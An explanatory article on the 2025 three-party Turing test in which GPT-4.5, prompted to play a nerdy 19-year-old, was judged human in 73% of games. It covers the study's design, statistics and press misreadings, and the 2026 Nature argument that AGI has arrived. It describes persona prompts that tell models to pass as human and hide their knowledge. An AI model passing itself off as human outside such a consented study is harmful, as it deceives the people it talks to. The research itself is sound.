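# GPT-4.5's 73 percent Turing test result and the claim that AGI has arrived

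## The Turing test and the state of play before March 2025

The Turing test, or imitation game, is a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell human from machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In March 2025 two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, announced a result under the title *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025): people who talked to a human and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks opened a commentary in *Nature* with that figure and argued that artificial general intelligence already exists. (Leon Bergen and Benjamin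 Bergen are different people.)

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI with broad, flexible competence comparable to a human's, unlike a program that can only play chess. Researchers disagree on a more exact definition, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. In *Beyond Turing*, a Communications of the ACM article about ways of testing language models, Huma Shah of Coventry University, who has run Turing tests, asks how anyone can build AGI without first agreeing on the "I". In the same article, the software engineer François Chollet describes intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so he has little use for the Turing test.

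### Turing's game

Turing thought that answering "Can machines think?" from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to conducting an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

The original version of the game has three human players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. All answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify the players by voice.

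Turing then let a machine take the man's part and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. This question is about performance, so one can answer it by playing the game many times and counting the errors, without first settling what thinking is. Some pages later, Turing restated the game with a man in part B. The version that researchers now use has one human, one machine and an interrogator who must say which is the human. The hidden human and machine are called witnesses, a word Turing used. In another reading of the game, the man and the machine both pretend to be women. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, grant that this gives both the same task of deception, but they suspect it makes the test weaker because the interrogator does not know that a machine may be present.

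Restricting the conversation to typed text also drew what Turing called "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities", so that a machine would not lose for lacking human skin. The interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness in his example pauses for about thirty seconds and replies 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he remarks that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A good player therefore had to imitate human failings as well as human abilities. Turing also concedes that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but lose because it does so very differently from a person.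 Philosophers have argued ever since about the opposite case, in which a machine wins without thinking.

### The 70% forecast and the 50% mark

The number most often attached to the test comes from a prediction elsewhere in the same paper. Turing believed that by about 2000, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Because it was a prediction, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, separate it from the test's criterion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, also doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success.

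Turing's 30% prediction still came to be treated as a pass mark. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, playing a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at a Royal Society event in London that it was human, and the press widely reported a pass. Critics objected that the persona of a young foreigner made judges more likely to excuse bad grammar and gaps in knowledge (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, *Human or Not?*, 2023).

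A pass mark based on Turing's forecast is lenient. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and must decide which is the human, so every wrong identification is a win for the machine. If *c* is the share of correct identifications, the machine's win rate is *w* = 1 − *c*. Turing's forecast, *c* ≤ 0.70, therefore gives *w* ≥ 0.30. A machine can meet that mark even if interrogators identify it correctly seven times in ten. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would do no better than a coin toss, and both *c* and *w* would be 0.50. When *w* is above 0.50, interrogators judge the machine to be the human more often than they choose the real person.

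A two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a single partner and judges it human or machine, needs a different benchmark. If suspicious interrogators judged 60% of humans and 60% of machines to be machines, both would be judged human 40% of the time, and the machines would be indistinguishable from humans at a rate well below 50%. The machine reaches parity when it is judged human as often as the human witnesses are. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) draws the same distinction and defends both formats as valid. Many two-party studies nevertheless use 50% as their benchmark, on the grounds that interrogators at 50% do no better than chance at spotting the machine. Jones and Bergen noted that even a witness that typed nothing might score 50%, because interrogators would have to guess.

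### ELIZA, language models and prompts

One remedy is to include a machine that people ought to recognize as one. The usual choice is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It matches patterns in the user's message and fills in ready-made templates, and its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. Users still read human qualities into it, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. If interrogators identify ELIZA as a machine but mistake a newer system for a human, they were paying at least some attention, and the newer system is doing something that ELIZA cannot.

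The newer systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes how they work, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete". At each step, the model adds a piece of text that plausibly follows what is already there.

An operator places written instructions, called a prompt, before the conversation. A persona prompt tells the model what kind of person to play and how to write. The most successful one in Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment described someone young and a little sassy who types in lowercase, spells badly, is poor at maths and never uses a full sentence where a word or two will do. The share of interrogators who took GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, for human ranged from 6% to almost 50%, depending on which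 of the prompts they tried was used.

### The two-party results of 2023 and 2024

For three decades the best-known attempt at a Turing test was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest whose judges never awarded the grand prize. LLMs changed both the scale of the experiments and the scores. In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released an online game in which players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4, and had personas, invented life stories, local news to draw on and artificial typing delays.

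Players were right in 68% of games overall. Jannai and colleagues compared this figure with Turing's forecast, but acknowledged that the comparison is loose. Each two-minute game allowed four or five short messages per side. Nobody had a fixed role, so players had to show that they were human while questioning the other party. Some imitated bots for fun. The game also had no weak baseline, such as ELIZA, to show how hard people were trying.

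Jones and Bergen addressed some of these complaints in their own public game, which had five-minute conversations, separate roles for interrogator and witness, and ELIZA as one of the witnesses. Across the 4,730 games they analysed, the best GPT-4 prompt was judged human in 49.7% of its 855 games. ELIZA did better than every GPT-3.5 witness, perhaps because it lacked the wordy helpfulness people associated with AI. Some interrogators thought it was too bad to be a modern system. The volunteers came through social media and had no reward for playing well, and a few human witnesses pretended to be machines.

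In the controlled 2024 study, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to roles and to types of witness. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, and each person played once.

| Two-party experiment | Longest chat | "Human" verdicts on machines | "Human" verdicts on humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, public game | 2 minutes | 40% (all bots) | 73% |
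| Jones and Bergen, public game | 5 minutes | GPT-4 49.7%, GPT-3.5 20% (best prompt for each); ELIZA 22% | 66% |
| Jones and Bergen, controlled study | 5 minutes | GPT-4 54%, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% | 67% |

GPT-4 passed by the rule that Jones and Bergen had fixed in advance, because interrogators judged it human 54% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance. They judged ELIZA human only 22% of the time, far below chance, so the test was sensitive enough to expose a poor imitator. GPT-4 failed by the standard of parity with humans, since interrogators judged real people human significantly more often, though the gap was modest. The study's rates imply that if half the partners had been GPT-4 and half human, interrogators would have been right in 56% or 57% of games.

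The rates at which humans were judged human look low. Jones and Bergen expected this because people more often mistake a person for a machine as they come to think better of machines. More oddly, GPT-3.5 scored 14% in the public game, over only 28 games, with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, but 50% with a lightly edited version of that prompt, a later release of the model and paid participants. A win rate evidently depends on the combination of model, prompt and judges, so it is risky to apply it to a different combination.

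### Why a third party should make the test harder

All of these experiments dropped Turing's second witness. Turing himself had mentioned a game without player B, which he compared to an oral examination. This version is easier to run because it does not need two people online for every game with a machine. It also keeps the machine's score from depending on the human it is paired with. In a game with two witnesses, a machine can win mainly because the human is dull or evasive.

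There are good reasons, however, to expect interrogators to do better when they question a human and a machine together. They can ask both the same question and compare the replies, and an answer that would pass on its own may look strange beside a real person's. They also know that exactly one witness is human, so they only have to decide which seems odder. In a two-party game, an interrogator who finds the witness slightly odd has to judge how odd people can be and how common machines are in the experiment. A general tendency to say "machine" also makes no difference with two witnesses, because the interrogator has to label one as human and the other as a machine.

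In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in single chats and in three-party games, where interrogators compared it side by side with a person. When the model was prompted to behave like a person, interrogators identified it in 22 of 31 three-party games (71%) and 18 of 41 single chats (44%). Without that prompt, the figures were 93% and 68%. The three-party games also lasted five minutes instead of two, opened with a quiz to screen out inattentive participants, and paid a bonus for a correct answer. Every partner in the single chats was a machine, so a habit of answering "AI" would have produced correct answers without any skill. The difference between the two formats was in the expected direction, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from the direct comparison.

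In the few three-party tests of LLMs before GPT-4.5, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time, according to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Rahimov and colleagues point out that one of those tests consisted of only ten games. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a research preview, an early release meant partly to find out how people would use it. It was a general-purpose successor to GPT-4, and like earlier models it needed a prompt explaining the game.

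## The March 2025 experiment: design, results and statistics

The 73% figure first appeared on 31 March 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a preprint posted online before peer review. It was still a preprint when the *Nature* commentary appeared. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in May 2026. This version kept all of the original win rates and added a study with 15-minute games.

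The 73 percent figure pools two experiments with five-minute games. Undergraduates at UC San Diego played in the first. The second replicated it with paid participants from Prolific, who were older and had no shared knowledge of a campus.

### One game, from lobby to verdict

Each game began in an online lobby, where software paired two participants and made one the interrogator and the other the human witness. The software never paired the same two people twice, and it was designed to give everyone four games in each role. Anyone who waited five minutes without a suitable partner went straight to the closing questionnaire, so about a quarter of the participants played fewer than four games as interrogator. After pairing two participants, the software picked an AI system to be the other witness.

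The interrogator's screen looked like an ordinary messaging app with two chat panels side by side, one for each witness. Interrogators knew that one witness was a human and the other an AI, as Jones explained in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The interrogator wrote first in both panels. Participants could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters, and the software blocked pasting. Neither witness could see the other's conversation.

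The five-minute clock ran for both conversations at once, so each got about two and a half minutes of the interrogator's attention. Interrogators could stop early if they had made up their minds, and the median game lasted 4.2 minutes. Conversations had a median of eight messages, roughly four from each side, and much of their content was small talk.

The interrogator then had to pick one witness as the human. There was no option for "both", "neither" or "don't know", but interrogators recorded how sure they were on a slider, which ran from a total guess in the middle to 100% confidence in either witness. They also typed a reason. One interrogator, who was 87% sure that witness A (GPT-4.5) was the human, wrote, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." Players learned who was human and who was AI only after their last game, so nobody could use the outcome of one game to do better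 in the next.

### Who played, and against which systems

Jones and Bergen recruited 138 undergraduates from the psychology department's participant pool, who received course credit. They excluded 12 who had taken part in a similar experiment, which left 126 with a mean age of 20.9. They also recruited 169 Prolific workers and excluded 11 for the same reason, which left 158 with a mean age of 39.1. The workers received $13.75 for a session of about 50 minutes, or $16.50 an hour. Jones and Bergen mention rewards for playing well only as an idea for future research.

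Jones and Bergen also excluded 31 games in which the interrogator had not exchanged at least two messages with each witness. That left 1,023 games, 447 played by undergraduates and 576 by Prolific workers.

Jones and Bergen sorted the six AI witnesses into four groups. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt was alone in one group, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large, openly available model from Meta, was alone in another with the same prompt. The third group held both models with the no-persona prompt, and the fourth, a control group, held ELIZA and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that also had no persona. Each interrogator was due to meet one witness from every group, in random order, so the two persona witnesses each played about twice as many games as any of the others. Jones and Bergen chose this design because they expected the persona witnesses to do best and wanted the most precise estimates for them.

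The grouping also meant that each interrogator judged GPT-4.5 with a persona at most once, so a single gullible person could contribute only one of its wins. But interrogators met two models playing the same character and might have recognized it the second time. Jones and Bergen decided in advance to discard the second meeting if interrogators were more accurate in it. They found no significant improvement in either population and kept all the games.

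That plan was part of a preregistration, a dated record of hypotheses and analyses that researchers file before they collect data. It keeps them from choosing a test after seeing which one gives the result they want. Both studies had the same six registered hypotheses. The central one was that interrogators would be unable to tell the persona witnesses from real people.

### The two prompts

In the no-persona prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model in two sentences that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. They then gave it the same background as in the persona prompt, including the rules as human players saw them, a description of the chat window, news up to mid-March 2025 and the songs at the top of the charts. For Prolific games they added the pay and session length, and for undergraduate games they added the current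 psychology courses. The software filled in a common American name, a city, a set of languages and the time remaining. Without such facts, a model could lose because it did not know how much the study paid or who had won the Super Bowl.

The persona prompt added a character to this background. The model was to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture, stayed calm and made little effort to convince anyone it was human. The character's knowledge was also limited: "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to." The model had to leave out apostrophes and final periods, keep most replies under five words, and use slang such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie) without overdoing it. It also had to be a little dry and occasionally ask a question back.

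This prompt came out of a long search. Jones had been running a public version of the game online, and mentioned in a funding request on Manifund, a website where people finance small projects, having tried around 60 prompts with very uneven results. The site later reopened in a three-party format, in which Jones matched visitors at random and each interrogator questioned one human and one AI. In an exploratory study of five prompts and seven LLMs, the persona prompt did best among the prompts, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B did best among the models.

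Picking the best of many combinations usually inflates the winner's score, because part of its lead is luck. Jones and Bergen avoided this by measuring the 73% rate afterwards, on new participants. Because of the selection, though, the figure describes a system that its operators had tuned for this particular game.

### The typing delay

An LLM can write a reply faster than any person can type one, so the software held its messages back. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

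delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the previous message) + thinking time

The factor of 0.3 represents average typing speed, and 0.03 represents average reading speed. The software varied both slightly from message to message. It drew thinking time from a random distribution that gave mostly short pauses and a few longer ones. If the two parameters in the paper are the distribution's shape and scale, the average pause was about 0.6 seconds.

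A 20-character reply to a 40-character question would therefore arrive after about 1 + 6 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 8.8 seconds. The implied typing speed is roughly 40 words a minute. At that speed, a full 300-character reply would have taken a minute and a half of a five-minute game, which is a good reason for another instruction in both prompts, to keep most messages under 30 characters. A "typing" animation appeared after two to five seconds whether or not the witness was human, so it didn't help interrogators tell which was which.

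### The win rates

The table gives each system's wins, its total number of games and its win rate.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
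| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

The headline figure combines the two populations:

(111 + 74) / (147 + 107) = 185 / 254 = 72.8%

Some of GPT-4.5's 73% win rate over 254 games could be luck. The standard error of a proportion *p* in *n* games is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.728 × 0.272 / 254), or about 0.028. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 67% to 78%, so even its lower end is far above 50%.

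The interval treats the games as independent, which is nearly right. No interrogator appears twice in the 254 games, but a human witness could play up to four games, and some may have faced GPT-4.5 more than once. The interval also covers only chance variation in sampling similar participants. It doesn't account for how the result might change with a different prompt or a different kind of judge.

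News reports often described the 73% more loosely. Live Science's *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test* said the model could "fool people into thinking it was another human" 73% of the time. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, wrote that it tricked the judges more often than the real participants did, but those participants were human and so were not tricking anyone. A reader might think that people chatted only with GPT-4.5 and that nearly three quarters of them came away convinced it was human.

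Interrogators had to choose which of two witnesses was human, even if they found both believable or neither, so the 73% includes slight preferences as well as firm beliefs. It would also be a mistake to compare this figure with GPT-4's 54% in the 2024 two-party study and conclude that the machines had improved by 19 points, because interrogators in that study judged a single witness.

The real people won the other 27%, or 69 games. A human witness's score in this format depends on the opponent. The same pool of people won 77% of their games against ELIZA and 44% against LLaMa with a persona, so the 27% is not a general rate at which interrogators recognize people as human.

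The confidence ratings suggest that GPT-4.5's wins were not just the result of interrogators guessing. More confident interrogators were more likely to be right against ELIZA and GPT-4o, but more likely to be wrong against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

### Why failing to beat chance counts as a pass

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing when its win rate was not significantly below 50%, whereas in most experiments researchers hope to show that a result differs from chance. Live Science instead compared LLaMa's 56% with Turing's forecast of 30%, but by that standard both models would pass even without a persona.

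One way to test a win rate is to compare wins with losses on a logarithmic scale:

*z* = ln(wins / losses) / √(1/wins + 1/losses)

If wins and losses are equal, *z* is zero. The denominator, the standard error, shrinks as the number of games grows, so the same win rate gives a more extreme *z* in a larger experiment. The formula reproduces the main *z* values in the paper. For ELIZA among the undergraduates, with 11 wins and 49 losses, it gives −1.494 / 0.3336 = −4.48. A *z* below about −1.64 is significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction.

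A non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no difference. The test yields a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if chance alone were at work. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reminds biologists that a *p*-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of chance but never for it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out that, in research generally, a real difference can also fail to reach significance because there are too few subjects to detect it.

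Prolific workers picked GPT-4.5 without a persona as the human in 32 of 76 games (42%). The difference from 50% is not significant (*z* = −1.37), so Jones and Bergen describe the system as indistinguishable from humans in that population. If the win rate had stayed at 42% over four times as many games, *z* would have doubled to −2.74 and the same system would have failed. When a non-significant difference counts as a pass, a system that wins less than half its games is more likely to pass in a smaller experiment.

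The standard remedy is an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, then testing whether the data rule out differences of that size in both directions. Suppose that any win rate between 40% and 60% is close enough to a coin toss. To show equivalence at the 5% level, a system's 90% confidence interval would have to fit inside that range. For LLaMa with a persona among the undergraduates, the interval runs from about 37% to 53%, so the data don't rule out that students could pick out the human more than 60% of the time. None of the six systems would meet this standard in either population, though GPT-4.5 with a persona would fail because it won too often.

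Jones and Bergen acknowledged the problem and took two precautions. One was to correct for having two persona witnesses. A pass by either would have supported the claim that a machine can pass, so the claim had two chances to succeed. They halved the *p*-values, which made it easier to detect a difference and so harder for a machine to pass. LLaMa's *p*-value among the undergraduates fell from 0.17 to 0.08, still above the 0.05 threshold.

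### What ELIZA's 23% rules out

The other precaution was including ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention, as in the earlier studies. It won only 23% of its games, significantly below chance in both populations, so the interrogators were not choosing at random. GPT-4o's similar score of 22% also suggests that they could recognize a poor imitation.

However, ELIZA is a 1960s program that is easy to tell from a person, so the check cannot show that interrogators would have noticed subtler differences.

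ELIZA's 23% win rate also doesn't show that all the interrogators were trying. Suppose, as an extreme case, that some guessed at random and the rest always spotted ELIZA. Random guessers would pick ELIZA as the human in half their games, so they would have to make up about 47% of the interrogators to produce that win rate. The true share was probably much lower, because many who chose ELIZA gave a reason, such as its rudeness, which they didn't expect from an AI.

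Guessing on that scale can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because random guesses would have pulled its score down towards 50%. If 47% of the interrogators had been guessing in the GPT-4.5 games as well, the other 53% would have had to pick GPT-4.5 about 93% of the time to bring the total up to 73%. Guessing would be a serious problem for a result near 50%, since it would move even an easily detected machine's score towards the pass mark.

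### Why a rate above 50% is stronger evidence

Jones and Bergen therefore put more weight on a harder test, which requires a machine's win rate to be significantly above 50%. Because the test is for a difference, a small sample makes it harder to pass, and inattentive judges do not help the machine. GPT-4.5 with a persona passed in both populations, with *z* = 3.86 among the undergraduates and 5.87 among the Prolific workers. Results this far above chance would occur less than once in a thousand experiments if the interrogators had been guessing.

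Jones and Bergen write in the paper that they know of nobody who has required this for passing. Jones had used much the same standard in the earlier Manifund request, where "passes" meant scoring significantly above 50%. Jones had put the chance of finding a prompt and setup that would do so reliably at 40%.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more than half the time, so they were responding to some difference between the witnesses, though they misread it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two were indistinguishable. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human correctly in 73% of these games. GPT-4.5 still passes under Jones and Bergen's one-sided rule, because a model fails only if interrogators identify the human better than chance.

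### GPT-4.5 compared with LLaMa-3.1-405B

LLaMa's overall win rate with a persona was 56%, which UC San Diego described as statistically indistinguishable from the humans. Prolific workers picked LLaMa in 65% of games, significantly more often than the real person, while undergraduates picked it in 45%, slightly but not significantly less often than the real person. The 19-point gap between the two populations is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. A sceptic can therefore reasonably say that LLaMa's result depended on who was asking the questions.

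GPT-4.5's result is much steadier. Chance could easily explain the gap between its scores of 69% and 76%, and both are well above 50%. All six systems did worse against the undergraduates, who were the better judges, but most of the undergraduates still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student. Oddly, a 19-year-old character did at least as well among Prolific workers, whose mean age was 39.

Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed as human at similar rates, 36% and 38%. GPT-4.5's rate was not significantly higher than ELIZA's in either population, and LLaMa's was significantly higher only among the Prolific workers. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18, so GPT-4.5 led only when both models had a persona.

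GPT-4o never received the persona prompt in this experiment, so the like-for-like comparison for its 22% score is with GPT-4.5 without a persona, at 36%. University and press accounts obscure this by listing GPT-4o with ELIZA as an older baseline, which makes it look as if one generation of models took OpenAI from 22% to 73%. In a two-party test that Jones and Bergen cite in the published paper, interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time.

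### From preprint to published paper

The results table has the same counts in both versions. Jones and Bergen changed the title to say that the models pass "a standard three-party Turing test" instead of "the Turing test", which acknowledges that researchers run the test in several ways. They also became more guarded about what a pass means. In the preprint's abstract, they mentioned implications for debates about what kind of intelligence LLMs exhibit, but in the new abstract they instead raise the question of how well the test measures intelligence.

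The PNAS version also corrects an overstatement. The preprint, as quoted by Live Science, said that a successful machine must appear more human than each real person it faces. The PNAS version says the machine must appear more human than half of them, which is what a 50% win rate implies. It also removes the minus signs that the preprint had put in front of GPT-4.5's above-chance *z* values.

The paper contains a few small numerical errors, none of which affects which systems passed. The text reports 445 undergraduate games, but the table adds up to 447, the number needed to reach the total of 1,023. The text also gives GPT-4o a win rate of 21%, though 27 wins in 125 games is closer to 22%. In one place, the *z* value for LLaMa among the undergraduates is −0.193, which appears to be the standard error copied by mistake. The counts give −0.961, the value printed elsewhere in the paper.

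OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute study, so they used GPT-5 instead. The 73% figure therefore still rests on the 254 games from 2025. Jones and Bergen have posted the anonymized transcripts of those games online, so other researchers can show the same conversations to new judges, including machines.

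## The case that AGI has arrived: the February 2026 Nature commentary

Ten months after Jones and Benjamin Bergen posted their preprint, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which gives the 73% figure in its second paragraph and argues that current LLMs already amount to AGI. The article is a Comment, a signed opinion piece that the journal had invited. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, traces it to a year of discussion among a philosopher of science (Chen), a machine-learning theorist (Belkin), a linguist and computer scientist (Leon Bergen) and a specialist in the ethics and policy of AI (Danks). Jones and Benjamin Bergen announced their result at the same university during those discussions.

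### The argument in six steps

Chen and colleagues wrote an essay and did not number their premises, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence. They are the standard case.
2. General intelligence consists of breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains.
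3. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superintelligence, which would exceed human abilities.
4. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
5. Fairness requires us to apply the same standard to machines.
6. Current LLMs show the necessary breadth and depth, and the best explanation is that they have general intelligence.

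The last step is an inference to the best explanation: accepting the hypothesis that would best explain all the evidence if it were true. A teacher reasons this way when a student writes a good essay and then answers questions about it well. Understanding explains the whole performance better than luck does, though luck could explain one good answer.

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Duraisamy explains in the blog post *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they see a problem with this definition, which is that it doesn't specify which human. No actual person would meet a standard that combined the best experts in every field, so they compare LLMs with individuals. Nobody expects an ordinary physicist to match Einstein. Humans also can't do anything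 like an octopus's independent control of its eight arms, but this doesn't count against human intelligence.

They also decline to set an exact threshold for general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosophy news post from the day of publication, they consider any precise line arbitrary but think clear cases are enough to judge by. Humans clearly have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

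The philosopher Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), calls the informal definition circular, because people often call a task "cognitive" when it requires intelligence. He also finds the account of breadth and depth too broad, because defining intelligence by performance would count a good imitation as intelligence, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would count pyrite as gold. The list of domains partly answers the first objection, since one can check whether a system solves mathematical problems without first defining cognition. The gold example is harder to answer, because although people recognized gold from clear cases long before they had chemistry, pyrite sometimes fooled them.

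Other critics doubt that there is a single thing to define. The blog post *Turing cycles* treats human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues begin by setting aside the view that nothing has general intelligence, not even humans, and suppose that Turing would have agreed with them. Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, isn't convinced, because Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer but may not have thought of intelligence as universal in the same way.

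The demand for equal treatment in step 5 is also disputed. Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous that when we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we also know that a human brain produced it, and that using this knowledge is sound reasoning, not bias. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) adds that the known workings of LLMs already explain what they do. If either objection is right, behaviour that is good evidence of intelligence in a person can be poor evidence of it in a machine.

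### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues support the sixth step with three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last. Johnson describes the tiers as follows.

| Tier | What it asks of a system | Do LLMs meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
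| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few humans meet it |

The article opens with the 73% result, which belongs to the Turing-test tier, but its argument relies on the result less than that position suggests. A system can hold an adequate conversation without passing for a person, and GPT-4.5 presumably did so even without a persona, when it won only 36% of its games. The persona drew on slang and internet culture, but Chen and colleagues write, in a passage that Catholic World Report quotes, that a generally intelligent system need not "understand human cultural references". By their definition, a machine could therefore fail the Turing test and still be generally intelligent.

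The argument depends more on the expert tier. In the discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on Leiter Reports, another philosophy blog, one supporter cited the Google DeepMind model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. LLMs had also begun to contribute to research by solving some Erdős problems, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that these solutions mostly recombine existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people knew about them.

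That reply was reasonable in February but is much weaker now. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an internal model generated the proof, and OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. Such a result comes much closer to the superhuman tier than the Erdős problems did.

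Feser argues that all of this evidence reduces to an appeal to the Turing test. That description doesn't fit the expert tier, because olympiad judges check whether a proof is correct, not whether its author seems human. Still, both tiers consist of behaviour, so anyone who rejects behaviour as evidence of intelligence will reject both.

The evidence also comes from different systems. GPT-4.5 took the Turing test, while a Gemini model achieved the olympiad result. Together, these results don't show that either model has broad ability, just as one person's brilliant chess and another's good poems don't show that either person does. A single later model may well be able to do everything in the first two tiers, but the 73% figure is no evidence of that. AGI Society warns about a similar mixing of systems in the case of GPT-6 Astra, which did not find the Navier–Stokes proof itself. A contributor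 to Leiter Reports asked more generally what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, since companies decide where one model ends and the next begins.

### How a preprint became a premise

Chen and colleagues link GPT-4.5's Turing test result to general intelligence in their opening paragraphs, which Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) reproduces. Jones and Benjamin Bergen had not claimed that winning the game made the model generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues say Turing asked whether machines could show flexible, general, humanlike competence, such that they could pass for human. They write that the answer "looks like 'yes'", citing first the 73% result and then a finding that readers preferred literary texts by LLMs to texts by human experts. Because their version of Turing's question combines general competence with passing for human,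 they can treat a result about imitation as evidence of general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues write of machines that pass themselves off as human to "unaware humans", but the interrogators in San Diego knew that one of their two witnesses was an AI. In that respect the test was harder to pass than the article suggests. The opening also leaves out the persona prompt. It adds that GPT-4.5 did better than actual humans, but this only restates the 73%, because the interrogator in a three-party test picks one of the two witnesses as the human.

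Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Chen and colleagues could add GPT-4.5's 73 percent result from an experiment with human judges, and they published in a leading journal. A technologist writing at Conffab found it "quite extraordinary" that *Nature* was in effect saying that AI had human-level intelligence.

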